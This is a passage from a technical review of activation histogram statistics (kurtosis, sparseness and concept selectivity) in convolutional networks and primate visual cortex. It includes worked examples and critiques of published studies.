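However, an informative direction can still produce a bell-shaped histogram. Suppose two equally common groups of images have Gaussian responses with standard deviation 1 and means 1 apart. The combined histogram looks like a bell, with an excess kurtosis of −0.08, yet a threshold halfway between the means sorts 69% of the images correctly. The rule can also fail the other way, because unequal lengths produce heavy tails in most directions. *Projection pursuit via kernel mean embeddings* (Duembgen, 2024) therefore describes a search for projections that differ from a Gaussian mixture derived from the data, so that heavy tails that come only from unequal lengths should not count as a discovery.

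### Edge filters on photographs

An edge filter has positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other that sum to roughly zero, so its response is near zero on a patch of uniform brightness and large, either positive or negative, where dark meets light. Much of a photograph is sky, wall or skin with little change in brightness, so small responses are common.

Field (1987) studied such filters as a model of simple cells. He used Gabor functions, which look like a few ripples that fade with distance from the centre. He applied banks of them to the six photographs, varying the bandwidth (the range of spatial frequencies to which each filter responds) while keeping the total number of responses about the same. He then calculated how much of the total response variance came from the most active 1%, 5% or 20% of responses. With the possible exception of one image, the variance was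 most concentrated at bandwidths between 0.5 and 1.5 octaves, which are also typical of simple cells. Field acknowledged that six photographs are a small sample. In *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?* (1994), he repeated the comparison with 55 scenes, using kurtosis as the measure, and found that it also peaked at the bandwidths of cortical cells.

Ruderman and Bialek passed their woodland photographs through a filter of only 2 by 2 pixels, and the histogram of its outputs was close to exponential over nearly four powers of ten in probability. They report the same for almost any local filter whose output is zero for uniform brightness. In a double exponential distribution, about 1 value in 1,200 is more than five standard deviations from the mean, compared with about 1 in 1.7 million in a Gaussian.

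Field's 1994 paper traces this structure to the phases of the image. Any image is a sum of waves, each with an amplitude and a phase. The phase sets where the wave's crests fall. At an edge, waves of many frequencies line up. Scrambling the phases while keeping the amplitudes would leave the correlations between pairs of pixels unchanged, but a filter that passes many frequencies would then add up many unrelated waves, and its output would be close to Gaussian. The heavy tails in the outputs of edge filters must therefore come from a kind of dependence between pixels that pairwise correlations do not capture.

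Training can make responses even more peaked. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns to reconstruct patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs, with a penalty for using many patterns at once. Most patterns became localised and oriented, like the receptive fields of simple cells. The trained patterns' coefficients had a kurtosis of 20, compared with 7.0 for the initial random patterns.

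An ordinary edge unit should have lower kurtosis than these figures suggest. The model adjusts all the coefficients for a patch together and pushes small ones towards zero, so a coefficient isn't a plain weighted sum of pixels. Olshausen and Field attribute the positive kurtosis of the random patterns to this step. The difference between 20 and 7.0 is more informative, since both sets went through the same procedure.

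### Baddeley's objection

Roland Baddeley argued in 1996 that the heavy tails of edge filters' outputs can be explained by how contrast varies from place to place in natural images. For filters that give zero on uniform brightness, Baddeley found that this variation alone predicted the output distribution well, including its kurtosis. Such a filter would have heavy tails even if it were tuned to nothing in particular, so heavy tails alone don't show that edge filters have picked out something important in images.

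The effect is easy to calculate. Write the response as r = s × g, where g is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and s is the local contrast, independent of g. Then

kurtosis of r = 3 × (mean of s⁴) / (mean of s²)²

If s is constant, the kurtosis is 3, the value for a Gaussian. If s varies, the mean of s⁴ is greater than the square of the mean of s², so the kurtosis is above 3. Suppose half the patches are smooth, with s = 1, and half are busy, with s = 3. The mean of s² is (1 + 9)/2 = 5 and the mean of s⁴ is (1 + 81)/2 = 41, so the kurtosis is 3 × 41/25 = 4.92, an excess of 1.92.

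The response is Gaussian within each kind of patch, but the mixture is more peaked and has longer tails than a Gaussian with the same variance. The mixture's density at zero is about 49% higher, mainly because of the smooth patches. About 1.27% of its values, nearly all from busy patches, lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, compared with 0.27% for the Gaussian.

The same calculation shows why adding more pixels doesn't make the response Gaussian. Let each pixel in a patch be s times an independent Gaussian value, with the same s for the whole patch. The pixels are then uncorrelated, but any weighted sum of them is still s times a Gaussian, so its kurtosis is 4.92 whether the filter covers 10 pixels or 10,000. The tails can be heavier if s varies continuously. For example, if s² follows an exponential distribution, r follows a double exponential distribution, the shape that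 Ruderman and Bialek measured.

Ruderman and Bialek illustrate the mechanism with five minutes of "The Blue Danube", whose amplitudes also have a nearly exponential histogram. Quiet passages produce the peak at zero, and loud passages produce the tails. Each passage lasts for a while, so slowly turning a volume knob to even out the loudness would remove both the peak and the tails.

Baddeley also argued that maximising kurtosis leads to the wrong filters. The filter with the highest kurtosis among those he tested was the difference between two neighbouring pixels, which also had the worst signal-to-noise ratio. Choosing oriented filters by kurtosis would have produced only vertical ones, whereas simple cells prefer many orientations. This seems to conflict with Field's finding that kurtosis peaks at the bandwidths of cortical cells, but the two may be compatible because Field compared bandwidths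 within one family of filters, and the filter with the highest kurtosis in a family need not have the highest kurtosis overall.

Variation in local contrast can produce high kurtosis, so high kurtosis alone doesn't prove that a filter is tuned to something meaningful. This is weaker evidence that tuning makes no difference, because edges are places of high local contrast, and a prediction based on local contrast therefore already includes some of their effect. Olshausen and Field's learned patterns also had far higher kurtosis than random ones on the same photographs, which varying contrast alone doesn't obviously explain. A useful check for a unit in a network is to compare its kurtosis with that of random filters of the same size whose weights sum to zero, applied to the same images. Only the kurtosis in excess of those filters' is evidence about the unit's own tuning.

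### Dividing by local contrast

If varying contrast causes the heavy tails, dividing by the contrast should remove them. In the example with smooth and busy patches, r/s is exactly the Gaussian g. Ruderman and Bialek tried this on their photographs. For each pixel they took a small square around it, subtracted the square's mean from the pixel's value and divided by the square's standard deviation:

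normalised value = (value − local mean) / local standard deviation

The histogram came closest to a Gaussian with squares of 5 by 5 pixels. The sizes of brightness gradients were also distributed almost as they would be in Gaussian images. Operations of this kind are called divisive normalisation, and Ruderman and Bialek compare theirs to contrast gain control in the retina, which adjusts the strength of a cell's response to the surrounding contrast.

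Part of the improvement may be automatic. If the square includes the pixel itself, the normalised value can't exceed √24, or about 4.9, because an extreme pixel also raises the standard deviation of its own square. A double exponential would have about 1 value in 1,000 beyond that point. The bound therefore shortens the tails of the histogram, but it can't explain a good fit in the middle.

In *Scale Mixtures of Gaussians and the Statistics of Natural Images*, Wainwright and Simoncelli (1999) studied wavelet coefficients, the outputs of filters at several scales and positions. They found that individual outputs had heavy tails and that the variances of different outputs were dependent. Scale mixtures accurately described both. A heavy-tailed histogram for one filter could have many causes, but outputs that tend to be large together suggest a shared factor such as local contrast. Wainwright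 and Simoncelli also estimated the hidden scale factors from the image and used them to make the coefficients Gaussian.

In practice the contrast has to be estimated, and a poor estimate itself creates heavy tails. Suppose the scale-mixture model is exactly right and the contrast is estimated from n independent neighbouring responses with the same s. The normalised response then follows Student's t distribution, with an excess kurtosis of 6/(n − 4) for n above 4. This is 0.3 with 24 neighbours and 1 with 10. With 7 it is 2, slightly above the 1.92 of the unnormalised example. A larger neighbourhood reduces the error but is more likely to include places with a different contrast.

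Sinz and Bethge (2013), in *Temporal Adaptation Enhances Efficient Contrast Gain Control on Natural Images*, found that divisive normalisation with fixed constants was rather inefficient at reducing local contrast correlations. Letting one constant adapt to recent contrast reduced them more effectively. Filters can therefore each have a bell-shaped histogram and still depend considerably on one another.

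### Which low-level units should give a bell

An edge unit's pre-activations on photographs should be nearly Gaussian if they are divided by a good estimate of local contrast. Otherwise, their histogram should have a sharp peak and heavy tails. A unit with random weights spread over many input dimensions should also have a bell-shaped histogram, but only if the input vectors have similar lengths and are nearly at right angles to one another.

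Units that average brightness or colour over a patch have weights that don't sum to zero, so their histograms largely follow the distribution of brightness or colour in the dataset. Averages from Ruderman and Bialek's images of woods had straight tails on a logarithmic plot, so averaging doesn't guarantee a bell-shaped histogram. When the histogram of such a unit is bell-shaped, the shape may come from the colours of the images, as Chapman and Farvardin proposed.

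Some of the normalisation steps built into many networks can make a unit's responses more bell-shaped, but batch normalisation cannot once training is over. It subtracts one fixed number from the unit's values and divides them by another, so the histogram shifts and stretches but keeps its skewness and kurtosis. Layer normalisation rescales the values for each input separately to a common mean and spread. Before any learned adjustment, this gives all inputs the same length, which is one of the two conditions for most projections to be Gaussian. If the rescaling covers a whole image, smooth and busy regions within it still differ in contrast, and only dividing by a local measure of contrast removes those differences.

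The histogram's shape also depends on how positions are sampled or averaged. A histogram of pre-activations at all positions combines smooth sky with busy foliage, which produces a scale mixture. Taking one position from each image doesn't avoid this, because the contrast at that position differs between images. Averaging an edge unit's pre-activations over each image cancels positive responses against negative ones, so apart from effects at the image border, the average is close to the bias for every image.

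After a ReLU, negative responses can't cancel positive ones when activations are averaged over an image. If the bias is near zero, the mean activation reflects how much edge contrast the image contains. A histogram of these means across the dataset may well have a hump, because most photographs have some edges. The hump shows how contrast varies between images, and it can appear even if the pre-activations at individual positions have a sharp peak and heavy tails.

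## Whether responses become sparser in deeper layers

In several convolutional networks, activation histograms have longer tails in deeper layers, but the share of inputs on which units fire can rise, fall or stay level with depth, depending on the network, the dataset and the training method. Responses do not necessarily become sparser with depth, because a deep unit can respond to more specific combinations of features, which makes it fire less often, and also to more variants of those combinations, which makes it fire more often.

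### Combinations and variants

Suppose a unit fires only when three features are all present, and each feature is present, independently of the others, on 20% of images. The unit's firing frequency is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%. Now suppose a unit in a later layer fires for any one of ten such combinations, which are also independent of one another. It stays silent only when all ten are absent, so its firing frequency is

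1 − (1 − 0.008)¹⁰ ≈ 0.077

or about 7.7%. If it accepted 28 combinations, it would fire on 20% of images, as often as each of the original features occurs.

With the same weights, a ReLU unit can require all of its input features or just one, depending on its bias. Suppose a unit has three inputs, each with a weight of 1, and each input is 1 when a feature is present and 0 when it is absent. Each feature appears independently in 20% of images. With a bias of −2.5, the pre-activation is above zero only when all three features are present, so the unit fires on 0.8% of images. With a bias of −0.5, any one feature is enough, and the unit fires on 48.8%. Many convolutional networks also contain max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block of positions. If a unit fires independently at 0.8% of positions, the maximum over a 2-by-2 block is above zero in 3.2% of blocks.

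Features in photographs are correlated. An eye, a nose and a mouth usually appear together, so a unit that requires all three may fire almost as often as one that requires only an eye. Likewise, if ten variants of a feature usually occur in the same images, a unit that responds to any of them fires only slightly more often than one that responds to a single variant.

A unit can tolerate variation without being less selective. *Selective IT neurons are selective along many dimensions* tested neurons in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex (IT) with eight shapes at different sizes, positions and orientations. Neurons that responded more sparsely along series of gradually changing shapes also kept their preferences among the eight shapes better when the size changed (the correlation across neurons was 0.55). The correlation was 0.39 for position and 0.33 for orientation. However, this kind of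 tolerance concerns only the pattern of preferences, and a neuron can keep exactly the same preferences while responding much more weakly to small shapes than to large ones. The result therefore does not show that tolerant neurons respond to more images.

### Longer tails in three classifiers

Chapman and Farvardin studied the image classifiers ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and VGG-19 on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes), and Imagenette2 (a ten-class subset of ImageNet). They fitted uniform, Gaussian, exponential, gamma and Weibull distributions to each filter's non-zero values on the training images. The exponential is a special case of the gamma and Weibull distributions, which have an extra shape parameter.

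They then compared each fit with the histogram for held-out test images, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero when two distributions are identical. After the first layer, the uniform and Gaussian distributions fitted very poorly for every network and dataset. The exponential fitted much better, and the gamma and Weibull distributions fitted significantly better than the exponential.

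This ranking is weaker evidence against Gaussian pre-activations than it appears. The values seem to be activations after the ReLU, since the Weibull distribution allows no negative values and the fits exclude zeros. If a unit's pre-activations were exactly Gaussian with mean zero, the ReLU would keep only the right half of the bell curve. The divergence from that half to the best-fitting exponential is 0.05, compared with 0.19 for the best-fitting Gaussian, so the exponential would still fit better. That half also has no hump, which may partly explain why Chapman and Farvardin saw no bell curves from the third extracted layer onward.

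Their analysis of the tails is more informative, because a rectified Gaussian always has a tail that falls off faster than an exponential. A tail longer than exponential would therefore rule out Gaussian pre-activations. Chapman and Farvardin took the highest 1% of values and fitted a Weibull distribution with the density

f(x) = θk (θx)^(k−1) e^(−(θx)^k)

They measured tail length with θ, which increased from layer to layer and eventually exceeded 1, the value above which they call a tail long. In the last layer, θ fell sharply on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100 or Imagenette2. They attribute this difference to MNIST and CIFAR-10 being easier. That explanation is doubtful, because Imagenette's creator describes its ten classes as easily classified.

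A more serious problem is that θ, as printed in the formula, multiplies x and so sets only the scale of the distribution, not the length of its tail. If every activation were half as large, θ would double and the histogram would keep its shape. The parameter k determines the tail length. The tail is about as short as a Gaussian's when k = 2, exponential when k = 1, and longer when k is below 1. Under the printed formula, a rising θ would mean that activations shrink with depth.

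Chapman and Farvardin probably plotted 1/k. They describe values up to 0.5 as indicating tails no longer than a Gaussian's, values up to 1 as indicating tails no longer than an exponential's, and higher values as indicating long tails. Those cut-offs are right for 1/k and make no sense for a scale parameter. If they did plot 1/k, their conclusion about tails holds and the formula contains a notation error. Their code is public, so readers can check this.

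Pooling the activations of several units into one histogram can also produce a misleading tail. Suppose the activations of every channel in a layer are exponentially distributed, with mean 1 in half the channels and mean 5 in the other half. Each channel has an excess kurtosis of 6, but the pooled histogram has an excess kurtosis of 11.3, and practically all of its highest 1% comes from the channels with the larger mean. Pooling cannot explain the poor fit of the Gaussian, because Chapman and Farvardin computed the divergence for each filter separately and then averaged. They do not state whether they also fitted the tails separately. If they fitted the tails to pooled channels, a growing difference in scale between channels could look like a lengthening tail.

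Even if the tails do lengthen, units need not fire less often, because the fits exclude zeros. For a Weibull distribution, the Treves-Rolls measure over non-zero values, a₊, which is lower for sparser responses, falls from 0.79 when 1/k = 0.5 to 0.50 when 1/k = 1 and 0.17 when 1/k = 2. If a unit fired on 30% of images in all three cases, the full measure a would fall from 0.24 to 0.15 to 0.05.

Chapman and Farvardin tested whether the classifiers depend on the long tails by removing the highest activations, and accuracy collapsed. Removing the lowest ones did little harm. Part of this difference arises because the highest activations make up much more of the total. In an exponential distribution, the highest tenth of values holds 33% of the total activation and the lowest tenth only 0.5%.

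A fairer test compares capping the highest activations at a limit with zeroing an equal number chosen at random. If activations are exponentially distributed, capping the highest tenth removes 10% of the total, the same as zeroing a random tenth. Capping did more damage in the experiment, which suggests that differences among strong activations carry more information than their number would imply. But if many activations are zero or the distribution has a longer tail than an exponential, capping removes more of the total than random zeroing does, which may explain some of the extra damage.

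Chapman and Farvardin also examined random pairs of units. Beyond the first two layers, the two units' ordinary values were roughly unrelated, but their extreme values tended to occur together. Chapman and Farvardin suggest that polysemantic units, natural image statistics or both could be responsible. A factor such as local contrast, which strengthens many units' responses at once, would have a similar effect. Because strong responses may fall on the same images, long tails in many units don't imply that each image strongly excites only a few of them.

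### A bell curve with rare outliers

A unit in a deep layer can have a bell-shaped histogram and still respond extremely strongly to one kind of image. Horváth and Al-afandi (2020), in *Filtered Batch Normalization*, found one in VGG-16 with batch normalisation, using the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. They recorded values after each channel was normalised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but before the learned rescaling and the ReLU.

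The activations of channel 453, picked at random from the last convolutional layer, looked Gaussian apart from a few extreme values. Only 51 images produced values above 14 standard deviations, and all 51 showed people with masks.

If the learned rescaling did not shift this distribution, the channel would fire at about half of all positions, so it would not be sparse by firing frequency, even though its most extreme responses are rare and specific. This is only one channel, and Horváth and Al-afandi judged the bell shape from a plot, so the example shows that such units exist but not how common they are.

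Whether kurtosis reveals these outliers depends on how one builds the histogram. Suppose each of the 51 images has a single position at exactly 14 standard deviations and everything else is Gaussian. The layer's feature map has 196 positions, so a histogram of all positions contains 9.8 million values, and the outliers raise its excess kurtosis only to about 0.2. In a histogram with one value per image, 51 values at 14 standard deviations would raise it to about 38.

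Every layer of VGG-16 had values more than 7 standard deviations from the mean, and the extremes were larger near the output. The three fully connected layers at the end, in which each unit receives every value from the previous layer, had values as far as 140 standard deviations below the mean. Negative extremes don't lengthen the tail of the activation histogram if a ReLU follows, because the ReLU sets them to zero.

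ResNeXt-101, a deeper classifier, had values beyond 40 standard deviations. Their size rose and fell periodically through the network and did not appear to depend on depth. The largest values were in the last layer of each bottleneck block, a small group of layers that the architecture repeats many times. Horváth and Al-afandi did not investigate the cause. Comparing two layers in such a network could show outliers growing or shrinking, depending on where the layers are in their blocks.

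### Kurtosis unit by unit

Dong and Hu (2016), in *Statistics of Visual Responses to Object Stimuli from Primate AIT Neurons*, computed kurtosis separately for every unit in the last seven layers of VGG-19 (four convolutional and three fully connected). They counted each position of a feature map as its own neuron, so each convolutional layer had 100,352 neurons. They used two image sets, the 806 object photographs from the earlier recordings in monkey IT and the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set.

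On both sets, mean and median kurtosis tended to rise through the four convolutional layers, although they were slightly higher in the second than in the third. A tail index fitted to each neuron's responses showed the same pattern. In the first two fully connected layers, kurtosis was usually below or close to that of the last convolutional layer, and in the final layer it was lower than in any other.

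The final layer has one unit for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and training directly rewards each unit for picking out its class. Dong and Hu describe the layer's output as probabilities. For each class, a perfect classifier would assign a probability near 1 to 50 of the 50,000 images and near 0 to the rest, which would give an excess kurtosis of about 995. The layer's low kurtosis suggests that they analysed the scores from which the network calculates the probabilities. If so, the units with the clearest assigned concepts had the least heavy-tailed distributions of the seven layers, but would have looked extremely sparse after their scores were converted to probabilities.

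The number of images also affected the comparison between layers. Dong and Hu drew samples of 100 to 50,000 images and found that average kurtosis rose with sample size. In the convolutional layers, it leveled off above about 10,000 images. In the first two fully connected layers, it was still rising quickly at that point, so a larger dataset might have narrowed their gap with the last convolutional layer or reversed it.

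### How often units fire

Potgieter, Mouton and Davel (2025), in *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations*, measured the share of activations that were exactly zero after the ReLU (1 minus the firing frequency) on 5,000 training images. They trained a network with four convolutional layers on MNIST and a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, each with and without batch normalisation and from four random starting points.

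In the VGG-16 without batch normalisation, the share of zero activations rose until about the fifth layer and then fell considerably in the last ones, so units in the final layers fired more often than those in the middle. With batch normalisation, the share of zeros stayed fairly high through the later layers. On MNIST, batch normalisation mostly had the opposite effect, making units fire more often in every layer except the last.

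Batch normalisation can affect firing frequency because, after standardising a channel's pre-activations, it multiplies them by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β. If the standardised values are Gaussian and γ is positive, the firing frequency after the ReLU is

f = Φ(β/γ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard Gaussian below z. The channel fires 50% of the time when β = 0 and 16% of the time when β = −γ. Training can choose any ratio in any layer, so the formula itself implies no trend with depth.

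The results do not completely isolate the effect of batch normalisation, because on CIFAR-10 Potgieter and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher for the networks with it, and the networks without it varied considerably between starting points in the last layers. But the falling share of zeros shows that firing does not always become rarer with depth in a trained convolutional network. Neurons in early layers can also fire rarely, as the curve detector in an early layer of InceptionV1 does, firing in only 11% of cases.

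Li and colleagues found in 2022 that sparse activations also emerged at all depths of transformers, including vision transformers such as ViT-B16 and transformers trained on text. Networks with more and wider layers had a smaller share of non-zero activations. This comparison between networks does not imply that later layers are sparser than earlier ones within any one network.

### Networks with random weights or labels

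A trend in sparseness with depth could come from the architecture alone, so the important comparison is with an untrained network that has the same architecture. Chapman and Farvardin did not make this comparison. Liu, Zhen and Liu (2020) came closer in *Hierarchical Sparse Coding of Objects in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* by disrupting trained networks, but they measured population sparseness, not lifetime sparseness.

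Sparseness was measured as how unevenly a layer's channels responded to a class, after averaging each channel's activations over positions and over the images of that class. It tended to rise with depth in both AlexNet and VGG-11. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation between −1 and 1, was 0.40 between depth and sparseness in AlexNet and 0.36 in VGG-11. However, the first layer was slightly sparser than the second, and the main increase came at the last convolutional layer.

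They then shuffled the weights within each layer, which preserves the weight values but destroys the learned filters. Sparseness then fell with depth (tau = −0.53 in AlexNet and −0.82 in VGG-11). Shuffling only the biases removed the increase, and replacing the ReLUs with a function that leaves every value unchanged produced a decrease. The increase in sparseness with depth therefore depended on both the learned arrangement of weights and the ReLU.

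Liu and colleagues' method of calculating sparseness makes this less conclusive. They standardised each channel's responses across classes, then rescaled all the values in a layer to between 0 and 1. The Treves-Rolls measure is sensitive to an added constant, so one unusually low value can raise all the others and make the layer look less sparse. They describe the result as similar when they took absolute values first, but the correlations they print are −0.44 and −0.52, so either the signs are misprints or the trend reverses. Population sparseness can also be high when the same units respond to every image, as Lehky and colleagues pointed out for cortex.

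Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer to reproduce the outputs of CLIP, a network trained on images and captions. Average activation rates differed more between classes after training than they had with random weights. In the trained networks, the rates were close to zero for most classes and high for only a few. This is good evidence that training can make units respond little to most classes, but Zhang and colleagues did not report the change layer by layer.

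Their theory also shows how a unit can distinguish classes very well while firing often. They proved that in a simplified two-layer network with two equally common classes, many units learn to fire on nearly all examples of one class and almost none of the other, and therefore on about half of all inputs.

Li and colleagues found that sparse activations emerged even when they trained networks with random labels or random inputs. Random inputs contain no objects for a unit to detect, so sparse activations alone can't show that a network has learned visual concepts.

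Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, found a different effect of random labels. They multiplied each weight by its input and counted the products large enough to pass a threshold, rather than measuring activations. In InceptionV3, another image classifier, training on correct ImageNet labels made large products rarer than in the untrained network, and training on random labels made them more common. Both results can be true, because a unit can receive many large products that cancel out and leave its pre-activation below zero.

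Models of cortex can produce sparse responses without learned connections. In *Selectivity and Sparseness in Randomly Connected Balanced Networks*, Pehlevan and Sompolinsky (2014) simulated randomly connected excitatory and inhibitory neurons driven by an input layer of selective neurons. Each neuron's total input varied little between stimuli relative to its mean. But strong connections amplified the variation and inhibition cancelled the mean, so the neurons still responded selectively and sparsely. Sparse responses in a later stage may therefore come from selective inputs and a suitable threshold, without any learning in that stage.

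In 2019 Mariia Vladimirova and others proved that, if a network's weights are independent Gaussian values, the distribution of a unit's value has a heavier tail in each successive layer. That distribution comes from drawing new weights each time while keeping the image fixed. An activation histogram is made by changing the image while keeping the weights fixed, so the theorem does not by itself predict that histograms will have longer tails in deeper layers.

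A chain with one unit per layer and no nonlinearity makes the difference clear. After three layers the unit's value is

z = w₃ × w₂ × w₁ × x

where x is the input and the w's are the weights. If x is fixed and the weights are independent Gaussian values with mean zero, the excess kurtosis of z is 0 after one layer, 6 after two and 24 after three. If the weights are fixed and x varies, z is just x times a constant, so the histogram has the same shape at every depth.

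The effect also shrinks quickly as layers get wider. In the two-layer version with n first-layer units, the excess kurtosis over random weights is 6/n, or about 0.01 for 512 units. The theorem concerns the extreme tail, which can be heavy even when most of the distribution is close to Gaussian. The theorem is useful for choosing assumptions about weights before training, but it does not explain the histograms that Chapman and Farvardin measured.

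### Comparisons with visual cortex

Tripp (2016), in *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex*, compared the last three layers of AlexNet and VGG-16 with recordings of 674 inferotemporal (IT) neurons, using nearly the same 806 images. Population sparseness (how sparse the responses to each image are across neurons), measured by kurtosis, was similar in the networks and in IT. Lifetime sparseness (how sparse each neuron's responses are across images) was lower than population sparseness in IT but higher than it in every network layer compared.

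Tripp attributes a disproportionate share of the networks' sparseness to some units that fired very rarely. His selection of units may have exaggerated this. He took the 674 units with the highest peak activations from each layer, which favours units whose strongest response is far above their usual ones. But selection cannot be the whole explanation, because Dong and Hu used all the units in VGG-19 and also found that lifetime kurtosis was usually higher than population kurtosis. The order reversed when they normalised the responses to allow for differences in average activation between units, though their tail index still gave the original order.

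The higher population sparseness in IT has a statistical explanation. Sidney Lehky and others, who analysed the recordings in 2011, reproduced it with a simple model in which neurons had different average firing rates. Each image then produces a mixture of small and large responses, much as pooling channels of different scales creates a heavy tail. They inferred that each IT neuron responds to a fairly simple feature but that the population covers an indefinitely large number of features. However, Dong and colleagues cite an earlier study of IT by Franco and others that found the two kinds of sparseness to be identical.

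The recordings may also underestimate the lifetime sparseness of IT neurons because they used only 806 images, and kurtosis per unit in VGG-19 was still increasing at 1,000 images.

Comparisons between cortical areas don't show a consistent increase in sparseness. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* cites earlier studies in which sparseness did not increase from V1 to V4, an intermediate area. Nicole Rust and James DiCarlo reported in 2012 that V4 and IT neurons were about equally sparse on natural images. IT neurons were more selective for combinations of features but also more tolerant of changes in them, and the two effects roughly offset each other. Liu and colleagues, however, cite recordings by Lehky and others in which population sparseness was higher in IT than in V1.

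*Deep Gated Hebbian Predictive Coding Accounts for Emergence of Complex Neural Response* modeled a series of areas in the visual cortex and calculated each neuron's kurtosis, a measure of sparseness, over all images. Kurtosis increased from the lowest area to the highest, although neurons in every area responded strongly to a few images and more weakly to many others. The model shows that sparseness can increase along a hierarchy, but the recordings from V1, V4 and IT are better evidence of whether it increases in the cortex.

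Neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, can already be extremely sparse. *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* reports responses to 2,250 natural images in two monkeys. On average, a neuron exceeded half its peak response on 11 images in one monkey and 9.3 in the other, or about 0.5% and 0.4%. One neuron responded most strongly when the lower rim of a cat's eye fell within its receptive field, the small part of the scene to which it is sensitive. A neuron can therefore respond to very few images even when the feature it responds to is much simpler than an object.

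The half-peak criterion makes these percentages hard to compare with those from studies that used a different number of images. With more images, a neuron's highest observed response tends to be higher, which raises the threshold. For a neuron with exponentially distributed responses, the expected peak over 100 images is about 5.2 times the mean, and about 7.5% of responses exceed half of it. Over 2,250 images, the expected peak is about 8.3 times the mean, and only 1.6% of responses exceed half of it. The V1 neurons were sparser still, with fewer than 1.6% of responses above half the peak, but the same neuron would look less sparse by this criterion if it were tested with fewer images.

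## Selectivity: splitting the histogram by concept

A unit is selective for a concept if its activations on images with the concept differ from its activations on images without it. Measuring this requires labels and two histograms, one for each group of images. The histogram of the whole dataset is a weighted average of the two, and very different pairs can have the same average, so the shape of the overall histogram doesn't show how selective the unit is. Even with labels, several common measures give high scores to units that fire mostly on images without the concept, especially when the concept is rare.

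### The histogram as a mixture

Let b be the base rate, the share of images in the dataset that contain the concept. Let p₁(r) be the distribution of the unit's activation r on images with the concept, and p₀(r) its distribution on images without it. The distribution over the whole dataset is

p(r) = b p₁(r) + (1 − b) p₀(r)

If the concept appears in 1% of images, p₀ has 99% of the weight, so the whole histogram looks almost the same as the histogram for images without the concept, except perhaps far out in the tail.

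Many pairs of p₁ and p₀ fit the same p. Let w(r) be the share of images with activation r that contain the concept. Then

p₁(r) = w(r) p(r) / b

p₀(r) = (1 − w(r)) p(r) / (1 − b)

Any w between 0 and 1 gives a valid pair, as long as its average over all images is b. Suppose a unit's activations are exponentially distributed with mean 1, and 10% of images show a dog. If the dogs are exactly the images with activations above 2.3, the unit detects dogs perfectly. If w is instead 0.1 at every activation, the whole histogram is the same exponential curve, but images with and without dogs have identical histograms, so the unit isn't selective for dogs at all.

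Two separate humps are more informative, because they suggest that the images fall into two groups. Someone who assumes that each group is Gaussian can estimate its size, mean and spread from the histogram. But those estimates can be wrong if the groups aren't Gaussian, and they don't identify what the images in a group have in common.

### A detector that is not sparse, and a sparse unit that detects nothing

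Suppose half the images in a dataset contain people, and a unit outputs 1 on those images and 0 on the rest. The unit detects people perfectly, but it is not sparse, because it fires on 50% of images and its activations have an excess kurtosis of −2, the lowest value any distribution can have.

For a perfect detector that is either on or off,

excess kurtosis = 1/(b(1 − b)) − 6

so the kurtosis depends only on the base rate. If people appeared in 2% of the images, the same unit would have an excess kurtosis of 45, although it would detect them no better than before.

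A unit that fires with the same strength on a randomly chosen 2% of images has the same histogram as the perfect detector at a base rate of 2%, and is just as sparse. But it fires on about 2% of the images that contain any given concept and about 2% of the images that don't, so it is selective for no concept.

With few images per concept, chance can make such a unit look selective. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images for each of 1,000 classes, so the lottery unit fires on one image per class on average. But there is a 96% chance that it fires on at least five images of at least one class. In that case, a researcher who searched all the classes for the best match would find one that activates the unit at least five times as often as the average class. Choosing the class using half of the images and measuring selectivity on the other half avoids this error.

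### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and precision

A detector gives a yes-or-no answer, so one has to choose a threshold and count every activation above it as a "yes". Three shares then describe how well the unit does:

- The hit rate H is the share of images with the concept that exceed the threshold. Other names for it are recall, sensitivity and true positive rate.
- The false-alarm rate F is the share of images without the concept that exceed the threshold.
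- Precision is the share of images above the threshold that contain the concept.

H and F each come from one of the two histograms, so they don't depend on the base rate. Precision does, because it combines them:

precision = bH / (bH + (1 − b)F)

*Evaluation* (Powers, 2020) gives an equivalent formula, H / (H + cF), where c = (1 − b)/b is the ratio of images without the concept to images with it.

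Suppose the base rate is 1%, the hit rate 80% and the false-alarm rate 2%. Of 100,000 images, 1,000 contain the concept, and the unit's activation exceeds the threshold on 800 of them. It also exceeds the threshold on 1,980 of the 99,000 images without the concept. Precision is therefore 800/2,780, or 29%. On a test set with equal numbers of images with and without the concept, the same unit has a precision of 0.80/0.82, or 98%. To match that at a base rate of 1%, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.02%, or one image in 5,000.

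Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is even less suitable for rare concepts. At a base rate of 1%, this unit has an accuracy of 97.8%, lower than the 99% from always answering "no".

The whole histogram does set some limits once the base rate is known. If a share q of all images exceeds the threshold, then

b × H = q × precision

because both sides equal the share of images that exceed the threshold and contain the concept. Neither H nor precision can be more than 1. A unit that fires on 2% of images therefore has a hit rate of at most 4% for something present in half of them, and a unit that fires on half the images has a precision of at most 2% for something present in 1% of them, if the threshold is zero. A higher threshold lowers q, so the second unit might still be a good detector.

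Some researchers calculate precision only for a unit's strongest responses. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, take the 60 images that activate a unit most and find the largest share that belongs to a single class. If the class has 1,200 images, even a perfect score covers only 5% of them, and the other 95% could have any activation below the top 60. They also calculate the hit rate at perfect precision, the share of a class's images that activate the unit more than any image from another class. This measure is so strict that a single mislabelled image with a very high activation can reduce it to zero.

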